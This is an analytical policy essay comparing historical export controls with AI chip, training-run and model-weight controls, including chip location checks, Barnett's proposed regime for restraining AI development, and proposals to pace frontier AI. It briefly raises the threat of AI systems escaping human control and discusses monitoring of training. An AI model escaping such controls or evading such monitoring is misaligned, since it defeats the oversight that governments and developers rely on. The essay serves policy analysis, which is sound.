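A wave of serious software flaws disclosed in October became known to some as "Black October." *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. Disclosed flaws are an ambiguous sign of harm, because defenders also use AI to find them. Partners with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Any they fixed before attackers had similar models were a benefit of that delay, even if it was short.

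## What the cases have in common and where they differ

People who disagree about whether a control worked often have different results in mind. Denial means the target does not get the dangerous capability while the control is in force. Delay means the target gets it later than it otherwise would have. Cost means the target gets it on time but pays more or settles for something worse.

The table dates the weakening of each control from when a determined outsider could get around it, which was often years before the government changed the law. The dating for centrifuges is based on Kemp's statement to MIT News that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

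| Controlled item | From | Weakened | Years | What eroded control | What stayed scarce | What control achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | 1984 | 1997–1999 | 13–15 | Mass-market processors, clusters | Nuclear test data | Delay, perhaps several years for India |
| Strong encryption | About 1950 | 1991 | About 40 | Published methods, free software | Strong encryption in common products | Denial for decades, then weaker security for ordinary users |
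| Gas centrifuges | 1960 | 1970s–1980s | 10–30 | Published reports, better ordinary industry | Well-run research programs | Delay, and purchases that spies could track |
| Made-to-order DNA | 2009 | Incomplete from the start | – | Sellers who don't screen, benchtop machines | Laboratory skill | Checks on most orders |
| Large armed drones | 1987 | 2011–2019 | 24–32 | Chinese and Turkish sellers | Satellites, foreign bases | Few American sales, but buyers went elsewhere |
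| Advanced AI chips | 2022 | Leaky but still in force | 4 so far | Smuggling, renting, Chinese chips | EUV machines, fast memory | Delay for China |
| Large training runs | 2025 | No law yet bans a run | 2.5–7 (forecast) | Better training methods | Money, data, secret methods | Reporting by developers |
| AI model weights | Each model's release | 3–7 months later | 0.25–0.6 | Rival models with published weights | Chips to run a model | A few months for defenders |

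The forecast for training runs covers someone with sixteen H100s trying to match a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The row for weights describes developers' own secrecy because governments have barely controlled weights so far.

The older controls look more durable in the table than they were. A control can last a long time simply because nobody is trying hard to get past it. For years after 1987, there were few armed drones for the missile regime to restrict, and few people outside government wanted encryption before the 1970s.

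The date for supercomputers is better supported, because the US government expected much the same thing. In a January 1996 rule, it predicted that computers of 7,000 Mtops (million theoretical operations per second) would be widely available on open international markets within two years.

### Five patterns and their exceptions

Civilian demand often determines how quickly control is lost. Sales of personal computers and workstations paid for the processors that made supercomputers uncontrollable, and photographers created the market for the quadcopters that armies now use. Large armed drones are an exception, since they have almost no civilian market and spread through sales to armies.

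Jet engines are a more troublesome exception, because they have a huge civilian market and are still scarce. Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues report in *Powering Proliferation* that Rolls-Royce earned about 2.5 times as much from commercial engines as from military ones in 2021. That money helps an established manufacturer survive when its military business is weak. But civilian demand seems to erode control only when it spreads a technology to millions of customers or brings in many new manufacturers, and demand for jet engines does neither.

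Information spreads faster than machines when the information is the finished product. PGP worked as soon as someone downloaded it, whereas Khan's stolen centrifuge drawings left Pakistan with years of engineering to do. A leak therefore ends control sooner when the recipient has less work left to do.

The window for control shortens when a use requires less of the input, just as it does when supply grows. AI training is the clearest example. Synthetic DNA is an exception, because the smallpox genome stays the same length as the technology improves. Some dangerous uses never needed the controlled input. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that engineers designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, so no limit on computers could have kept anyone from building a basic bomb.

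The requirement can also rise. A country that wants the best fighter has to match an engine that its rivals keep improving. If the requirement grows as fast as the outsider's supply of inputs, the outsider never catches up and the current holders keep control.

When a chokepoint fails, another input often takes its place. For drones, the chokepoint moved to magnets and motors, which shifted control from the United States to China. In the nuclear case, governments now worry as much about enriched uranium as about the machines that make it. Encryption is the exception, because once the methods were public and any computer could run them, there was little scarce left to control.

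Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, may be another case of a chokepoint that moved abroad. Lewis says in *H200* that the United States tightened its controls after the Soviet Union used imported tools to make quieter submarine propellers. American toolmakers then went out of business, leaving the United States dependent on foreign suppliers, including China. Lewis blames the controls, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Soviet Union had bought those tools from Japan and Norway, so American companies already had capable competitors.

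Rival states and small groups usually face different obstacles. China lacks the factories to make the best AI chips, while a criminal group lacks the money to buy tens of thousands of them. Published software and model weights remove much of this difference, because states and small groups can download the same files at the same time. Libya is an exception to the usual pattern. It had a state's money and a smuggler's help, but it failed because it lacked technical skill, a problem that usually stops amateurs.

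### Jet engines and the controls that lasted

The five older cases are well known partly because control eroded. People write more about failed controls than successful ones, because failures lead to scandals, hearings and studies. The cases can therefore show how control ends, but not how often it ends or how long it usually lasts. Working that out would take a list of everything governments have tried to restrict, including forgotten restrictions.

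Lewis's list has this problem. It describes six American controls that backfired, then mentions "a few successes" but names only one, designs for military jet engine components.

China has been trying to make its own fighter engines since the 1970s. In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold it the rights and machinery to produce the Spey engine for Chinese ground-attack aircraft. Holderness and colleagues say that production was supposed to begin in about ten years but took until 2013. In the 1990s Russia gave China a licence to build the Su-27 fighter, along with entire assembly lines, and Russian engineers advised Chinese engineers inside the factories. China used Su-27 technology as the basis for its WS-10 engine. Even so, evidence up to about 2022 shows that Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones.

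Espionage did not close the gap. In 2022 an American court convicted Xiaoqing Zheng of conspiring to steal turbine secrets from GE, according to FlightGlobal, and a Chinese intelligence officer separately targeted experts at Western aerospace companies. Holderness and colleagues found that China had failed to make good use of the stolen information. They quote David Markov of the Institute for Defense Analyses, who says many Chinese engineers and managers lack the know-how that comes from apprenticeships and decades of specialized work.

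This is tacit knowledge, like the laboratory skill that protects against misuse of synthetic DNA. War on the Rocks' *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* quotes Ashton Carter, a former US defense secretary, and co-authors on its military value: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Such knowledge is probably especially slow to acquire for engines, because a manufacturer cannot be sure that an engine will last for thousands of hours until one has run that long.

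*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so much more complex that the best ones are harder to copy than they used to be, despite globalization and the internet. Before the First World War, by contrast, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. The paper's examples support the claim for countries that want to match the leader. The claim doesn't apply to a country that can manage with something simpler, which is why Gilli and Gilli's doubts about drones have held up poorly.

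Export law only partly explains why engines have stayed scarce. Britain legally sold China the Spey engine, and China still struggled with it for more than three decades. Export law has more effect when a buyer needs finished engines. In 2025, a two-month ban on engine exports disrupted Comac, China's maker of large airliners. Asia News Network's *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine* reports that Comac delivered 13 of its C919 jets that year, after executives had talked of up to 75.

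Even this control is now weakening. Narayanan (2024), in *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development*, judged that the gap had started to narrow. Steve Russell, a GE executive, said in 2025 that Chinese engines were "catching up" but still needed an overhaul after hundreds of hours, compared with thousands for American engines. GE sells American engines and wants government money for the next generation, so Russell had reasons to make both points.

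Newdick (2026) reports in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* that domestic WS-10 engines have replaced Russian ones on China's J-20 stealth fighter. The upgraded J-20s that rehearsed for an air show on 4 December 2026 still used the WS-10, although China began developing a more powerful successor, the WS-15, in the late 1990s. Denial has failed in the sense that China can fly a stealth fighter without foreign engines. Its remaining effects are a long delay in matching the best Western engines and the cost of frequent overhauls.

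### Did CoCom work?

CoCom, the West's export-control group during the Cold War, is the longest test of such controls against a rival power. Marks (2023) gives it the most credit, writing in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* that export controls were critical to the West's victory. Galeev and Sastry also conclude in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that "for all intents and purposes, it worked," although much of their evidence is about how badly members enforced it.

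In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) are much more skeptical. They argue that a list of controlled goods tends to grow even when governments mean to keep it short, because almost any advanced industry has some military use, presidents use controls to punish bad behavior, and no official wants to be blamed for letting something through. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that, as the Economist put it, anybody could buy "at a thousand different places."

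Allies also failed to keep to the same restrictions. CoCom members granted thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s. Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary at first refused to sell the Soviet Union tools for making submarine propellers, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States ordered European companies not to supply a Soviet pipeline, and European governments told the companies to ignore the order.

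Meanwhile the Soviet Union was stealing Western technology it could not buy, and by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working on this. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained some 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

The two sides disagree partly because they define success differently. Marks judges CoCom by the outcome of the Cold War. Lind and Mastanduno say CoCom clearly failed if it aimed to keep the Soviet Union from becoming an equal military competitor. If it aimed only to preserve a Western lead, they say the answer is less clear and accept that controls plausibly helped. Galeev and Sastry seem to define success as something like preserving this lead, so they are closer to Lind and Mastanduno than their headline judgments suggest.

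It is unclear from estimates of the American lead how much CoCom contributed to it. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control work, wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 in the mid-1980s. That would mean the Soviet Union covered about sixteen years of American progress in ten years. This seems too fast, and the CIA estimated that Soviet chipmaking was still eight to nine years behind in 1986. The Pentagon wanted tighter controls, so it had a reason to emphasize what had leaked.

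According to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the CIA report called export controls only "possibly" a cause of the gap and put more blame on Soviet management. There is plenty of evidence of bad management. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found that 85 percent of design offices still traced drawings by hand. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer.

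The controls may still have made a difference. Soviet engineers had to steal a chip and copy it, and by the time they finished, Western companies had moved on to better ones. An efficient industry might have copied the chip quickly, and an inefficient one with open access to Western suppliers might have kept buying the newest version. The delay probably came from the combination of controls and inefficiency, so it is impossible to say how many years CoCom added by itself.

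In 1958, the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling proposed a stricter test, that a control should weaken the target's military enough to justify the harm to the country that imposes it. Merton thinks hardly anyone has measured this rigorously, and the available figures support that view. The Toshiba sale was worth $17 million. Estimates of the damage to American security included $8 billion and $30 billion, but the larger one assumed that the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines.

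How much American industry lost is uncertain too. Merton says that the US share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005, after Congress tightened controls, and later recovered to about half. Lind and Mastanduno report a fall from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005. Both sources blame export controls, but Merton's figures show a much larger loss.

CoCom failed to deny the Soviet Union the technologies it wanted most, but it probably delayed Soviet electronics by a few years. Lind and Mastanduno expect even less from controls on China, which trades with most of the world and is much better than the Soviet Union was at using the technology it obtains. They cite Huawei's phones and DeepSeek's models as evidence that the present controls are failing. These products are evidence that the controls have failed to deny China advanced technology, but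 only weak evidence that they have failed to delay it, since Huawei's AI chips still provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise argues that chip controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI, which would be a serious objection only if the controls were meant to prevent that development rather than delay it.

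### Where the AI chokepoints fit

How long a control lasted is a poor measure for AI because AI controls are so new. A fairer comparison is how far an outsider trails the leader.

| Technology | Who is behind | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Military jet engines | China | 30 years historically |
| Turbines for ships | China | 15 years |
| Soviet chipmaking, 1986 | Soviet Union | 8–9 years |
| Manufacturing of AI logic dies | China | 3–5 years |
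| Training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations | An owner of sixteen H100s | Nearly 4 years |
| Mass-market computers, 1995 | Any determined buyer | 2 years |
| AI model weights | Anyone with enough chips | 3–7 months |

The lag for training includes a year for the training run and is based on the assumption that the computing needed falls tenfold a year. The figure for computers is the Stanford study's estimate of how long a new model of computer stayed controllable.

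AI chips most resemble supercomputers. In both cases American officials set a limit on arithmetic speed, manufacturers designed products that stayed just below it, and buyers could connect many weaker machines instead. In January 2001 the Clinton administration loosened the computer controls for the sixth time since 1993, according to Wagner in *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. The Biden administration, by contrast, tightened the chip controls every year after introducing them, according to AI Central.

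The tighter approach was possible because the best AI chips depend on a few factories and on one company's EUV machines, whereas supercomputers came to use ordinary processors that dealers sold everywhere. In manufacturing, AI chips are therefore closer to jet engines, which also rely on experience that engineers cannot simply write down. But a data center can partly make up for poor chips by using more of them, while a fighter cannot make up for a poor engine by adding more.

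Large training runs are most like uranium enrichment. The centrifuge moved enrichment from vast, visible plants into small buildings, and better training methods are similarly shrinking the facilities needed to train AI models. In both cases, a smaller facility can produce something just as dangerous. However, developers keep many of their best methods secret, whereas the United States published reports on the centrifuge. A more important difference is that every country has to enrich its own uranium, but if one developer trains a model and publishes the weights, everyone else can skip the training run.

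Model weights are most like encryption software, though they cost far more to create and need far more computing power to use. Published weights also resemble the published genomes of viruses, because neither does anything until someone runs the model on chips or makes the virus's DNA. A company that rents out chips could therefore screen its customers, as a DNA synthesis company does. But someone who already owns sixteen H100s can run a large model without asking anyone, just as the owner of an old benchtop synthesizer can make DNA without placing an order.

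## When a government should act

A control takes time to set up, so a government has to start well before the window closes. Suppose the control will fail in $T$ years, a rule takes $L$ years to pass, and owners then take $S$ years to replace their equipment with versions that governments can control. Work must begin within

$$T - L - S$$

years. Take $T$ = 4, roughly how long an owner of sixteen H100s would need to match a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations if the computing required falls tenfold a year. With $L$ = 1.5 and $S$ = 2, the government has half a year left to start.

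| Years until control fails ($T$) | Example | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Supercomputers, counted from 1984 | 9.5 years from now |
| 6.7 | Sixteen H100s, computing needed falls 3-fold a year | 3.2 years from now |
| 4 | The same, 10-fold a year | 6 months from now |
| 2.5 | The same, 60-fold a year | 1 year ago |
| 0.5 | Weights that match a newly released model | 3 years ago |

The answer depends heavily on $T$. If the window closes in three years instead of four, the government is already six months late. If the date has already passed, this kind of rule cannot be ready in time, though a faster one might be. The letter that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 worked within hours because it needed neither a vote nor new equipment. Manufacturers can also save time by designing new equipment while legislators are still debating.

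### Chip location checks

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, gives some idea of realistic values for $L$ and $S$. It would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In early December 2026 Congress was still deciding whether to put it in the annual defense bill, so $L$ is already about 1.6 years. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee now supported a group of chip bills.

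Even if the bill passes, its requirements would not take effect immediately. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the House committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require basic checks, up from 180 days in the original. Better mechanisms could take about four years, two for an assessment and two more before they become mandatory. If the bill passes this month, they could become mandatory at the end of 2030, just when the window in the example closes.

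The requirement applies to chips that someone exports or transfers, so it would miss a chip that is already abroad and stays where it is. For a small group that needs only sixteen chips, $S$ lasts until the untracked chips wear out. $S$ = 2 seems reasonable if we consider only the old chips' share of the world's installed computing power, which will fall to a quarter after two years if the total doubles every year.

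The most promising way to check a chip's location is to time its answer to a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. A slow or missing answer could be due to smuggling, a poor connection or a chip that is switched off.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded that such checks are feasible at a "non-trivial" cost. They would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they also have significant shortcomings that, according to the report, people have neglected. The report recommends physical inspections to follow up on leads. If governments go ahead with the checks, it recommends letting companies try different methods before regulators require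 any one of them.

The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia is a member, but it privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing from Nvidia.

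### Barnett's closing window

Location checks are one part of a much larger plan in *The Closing Window*, in which Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects uncontrolled AI development to end in catastrophe. An earlier paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), called the laws, institutions and technology needed to restrain AI development an "Off Switch" and argued that governments should build it before they agree on whether to use it.

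Under Barnett's restraint regime, governments would enforce a ban on large training runs by monitoring big clusters, tracking new chips and limiting research. Countries would also inspect one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their nuclear arms treaties. People could keep using existing models.

The regime concentrates on training because running a finished model takes so few chips. Once a dangerous model exists, a government would have to monitor even small clusters. It also could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy, since training leaves copies on many chips. Barnett therefore wants to prevent the training of any "catastrophically dangerous" model. The term covers models that could cause catastrophic harm directly, that someone could modify to cause it, or that could help build a more dangerous successor.

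Barnett lists fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint, in four groups, and rates how easily governments could reverse each.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | – |
| Training thresholds | – | Training across small clusters; failure of limits on research | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI or more reasoning at run time |
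| Dangerous models | – | – | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run by itself |
| Politics | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | – |

These problems can make one another worse. Better algorithms do more damage if many chips are untracked, because more people can use them undetected.

All five nearly irreversible losses involve information, either a better method or a finished model. This fits the older cases, in which governments could sometimes recover machines but could never recover knowledge once it was published. The reversible losses are mostly political, and a government can recover from them if enough people change their minds.

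To keep the option open, Barnett recommends five kinds of action:

- **Tracking chips.** Governments should find existing stockpiles and require new chips to carry location checks that owners cannot turn off. They should also encourage small buyers to rent computing instead of buying chips.
- **Keeping chipmaking concentrated.** Chipmaking equipment should go only to countries that are likely to accept inspections later.
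- **Monitoring mechanisms.** Researchers need to develop ways to tell training from use that can withstand attacks by a government.
- **Visibility into capabilities.** Developers should have to report their models' abilities, their hardware and any incidents, and the law should protect whistleblowers.
- **Diplomacy.** The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their large data centers are.

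Most of these recommendations would preserve control of hardware, but none would stop algorithms from improving. Even with an excellent record of every large cluster, governments could find that a dangerous model no longer needs a large cluster. Barnett presents the recommendations as groundwork for a later halt, so this limits how long they would be useful more than it shows a mistake in the plan.

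### From "no clear signal" to "act early"

Barnett argues that governments should act early because they cannot see the points of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it. A government that waits for a clear warning may get it too late.

This does not by itself show that acting early is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the chance that the window closes in the coming year, $V$ the value of keeping the option of restraint, and $c$ the cost of keeping it for that year. Acting now makes sense if

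$$p \times V > c$$

Suppose the measures cost $1 billion a year and would prevent a 10 percent chance of losing the option. They are worthwhile if the option is worth more than $10 billion. If there is a 5 percent chance that governments would use the option and thereby prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe, the option is worth $50 billion. Someone who thinks governments would never agree to restraint, or that restraint would not work, should value the option much less.

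The lack of a signal strengthens the case for acting, because it makes waiting less useful. If a reliable warning were coming, a government could save its money until then. But the lack of a signal does not show that $p$ is large. People could make the same argument about almost any new technology, and governments cannot restrict them all just in case.

The window for training runs can also be estimated, though only roughly. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary enough to put the latest start in the table above anywhere from a year ago to about three years from now. That range is a good reason to begin cheap preparations immediately, but a weak reason for an immediate ban.

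Some of Barnett's recommendations are cheap and easy to undo, such as counting chips, requiring reports and funding research on monitoring. They fit Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions whose mistakes cost little to correct. Restricting equipment sales or discouraging small companies from owning chips would cost more. Barnett calls the costs of the whole package "relatively small" but does not estimate them.

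### Adaptation buffers and resilience

The main rival view is that dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, so delaying them helps only by giving society time to build defenses. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues for this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The adaptation buffer is the time from when a few developers first reach a capability to when it becomes widely available.

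Toner objects to trying to keep a fixed ability scarce when that ability gets cheaper to reproduce every year. The ability to help a novice make smallpox is one example. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first governments could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

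Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also urged governments to reduce the harm an ability causes at a given level of spread. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the case for this kind of resilience in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point to the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites. People responded with safer software, faster updates and rewards for reporting flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. For years, free tools have been able to find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have benefited from them.

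Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting access to AI can gain a few months at most. To gain more time, governments would have to restrict published weights and ordinary access to models, perhaps by licensing each release. Those restrictions would burden many people who had done nothing wrong, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could still make them ineffective. A country that had relied on them would then have few other defenses.

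This argument is strong for misuse by criminals and terrorists, where the danger comes from a fixed level of ability. It is much weaker when applied to the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which is Barnett's main concern. Toner explicitly excludes that risk and is less confident that people could adapt to it. Barnett and Scher doubt that defenses will always keep up even with misuse, because some biological weapons seem easier to make than to defend against.

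The two sides also agree more than their slogans suggest. Toner supports short delays before developers publish powerful models. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip export controls a modest intervention, but they object to making denying access the main plan.

### What a few months allow

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months. That is long enough for a well-run software company to fix serious flaws if it gets early access to the new model or a warning about what it can do. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to stronger encryption in the first half of 2027, so even two rich companies with expert staff could need most of that time for one task.

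Schools, hospitals and small power companies will take longer because many lack the staff to install fixes quickly. Toner suggests training for operators of important infrastructure, plans for recovering from large attacks, stockpiles of protective equipment, and drugs that work against many viruses. Few of these could be ready in seven months. The American rule on DNA screening will take full effect 21 years after an advisory board proposed it.

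If a defense takes $D$ years to build and the buffer lasts $B$ years, work must therefore begin $D - B$ years before the dangerous ability first appears. With a six-month buffer, a three-year program has to start two and a half years before any model has the ability. Toner wants better forecasts as well as short delays, because a good forecast starts the buffer earlier.

A government that invests in resilience still faces Barnett's problem of acting without a clear signal, but it wastes less if its forecast is wrong. Vaccine factories and secure hospital computers are useful whether or not anyone attacks with AI, whereas a system for monitoring training runs has few other uses.

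Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected resilience. Resilience requires money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order. This neglect weakens their case somewhat, because a government that cannot organize better defenses will gain little from advice to rely on them. It weakens the case for delay just as much, because delay without preparation only postpones the harm.

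### The costs of acting early

A government that acts early may control the wrong thing. Chatham House argues that American chip controls are based on the assumption that hardware will always be a chokepoint, although developers now make much of their progress through better algorithms and more efficient use of models. It recommends three layers of control: compute thresholds for training, limits on who can send which requests to a model and at what scale, and identity checks for customers who use advanced systems through the cloud.

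Layered controls help most when each fails independently of the others. If each of the three layers stopped 70 percent of attempts, fewer than 3 percent would then get past all three. But someone who downloads published weights and owns enough chips avoids all three. Layered controls are therefore better at protecting closed models than at containing an ability that an open model already has. Chatham House also warns that layers need cooperation between countries, and that Washington's frequent policy changes make it hard for allies to plan.

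Early controls can also harm a country's own industry. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) defended the decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. It argued that strict controls would shut American companies out of the high end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips replace theirs. It said this loss might be worth accepting if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, were only a few years away, but that AI progress had "hit a wall."

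The jumps in AI hacking ability that April contradicted that premise. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. By Brookings' reasoning, faster progress makes strict controls easier to justify. The lost sales are still a real cost, though American companies might not have made all of them anyway, because China also limits chip imports.

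A government that uses its leverage can also lose it, because buyers who are cut off start looking for substitutes. This matters less the faster the amount of input needed for a dangerous use is falling. Suppose an outsider has a thousandth of the amount needed, and strict controls make outside supply grow twofold a year instead of 1.5-fold. If the amount needed stays fixed, the outsider has enough after 10 years instead of 17. If it falls tenfold a year, the outsider has enough after 2.3 years instead of 2.6.

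Provoking new suppliers would be a serious mistake with a technology like the centrifuge, because its requirements hardly change. With AI chips, it makes little difference to how long a fixed AI ability stays out of reach, but it matters more in the competition between the United States and China, where Chinese chip production affects the size of the American lead for years. Tracking chips should weaken American leverage less than refusing to sell them, though some buyers may not want a chip that reports its location to the United States.

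### Pacing the frontier

Some people inside the AI companies want to slow development itself. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools for slowing development. Like Barnett, they wanted the tools to exist before anyone needed them.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree to limit the speed of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian countries. He thought "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make AI safer.

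In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejected a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable" and set out principles for a law, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

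The figures below are the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how much time these measures would gain (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies apply the wait to each new model.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
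| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

The training delay gains so little because Anthropic's research continues during it. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate also leaves out the delay's stated purpose, which is to protect the weights better. That protection could prevent a theft even if the next model arrives only three days later.

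*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same AI Futures model and got a similar result for superintelligence. Companies would lose little during the wait because they could keep doing research with their previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. The agreement between the two estimates is weak confirmation, since both depend on the AI Futures model. Even so, 126 days is only about a third of the shorter period that Amodei hoped to gain.

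A longer slowdown could let China catch up. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so slowing American companies by a year or two could erase the lead. Rhodium Group explains that this is why Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls want to slow China down too. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits export controls with protecting the American lead in computing power. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei therefore supports the Chip Security Act and two other bills, MATCH and AI Overwatch.

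Whatever Anthropic's commercial interest, the argument depends on whether controls can lengthen the lead enough. Lifland doubts they can, because making superintelligence safe might take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if those talks failed.

A slowdown by the leading companies alone could also shorten the adaptation buffer. If they lost four months while open-weight developers kept their pace, a lag of three to seven months could mostly disappear. Open-weight developers would probably also slow down somewhat, because some of them learn from the leaders' models. Delaying a model's public release while defenders use it would give them more time to prepare, but delaying its training would not.

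Chip controls may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Amodei's first essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and China's government dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). But the controls don't completely rule out an agreement. The United States and China took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, while American chip controls were in force.
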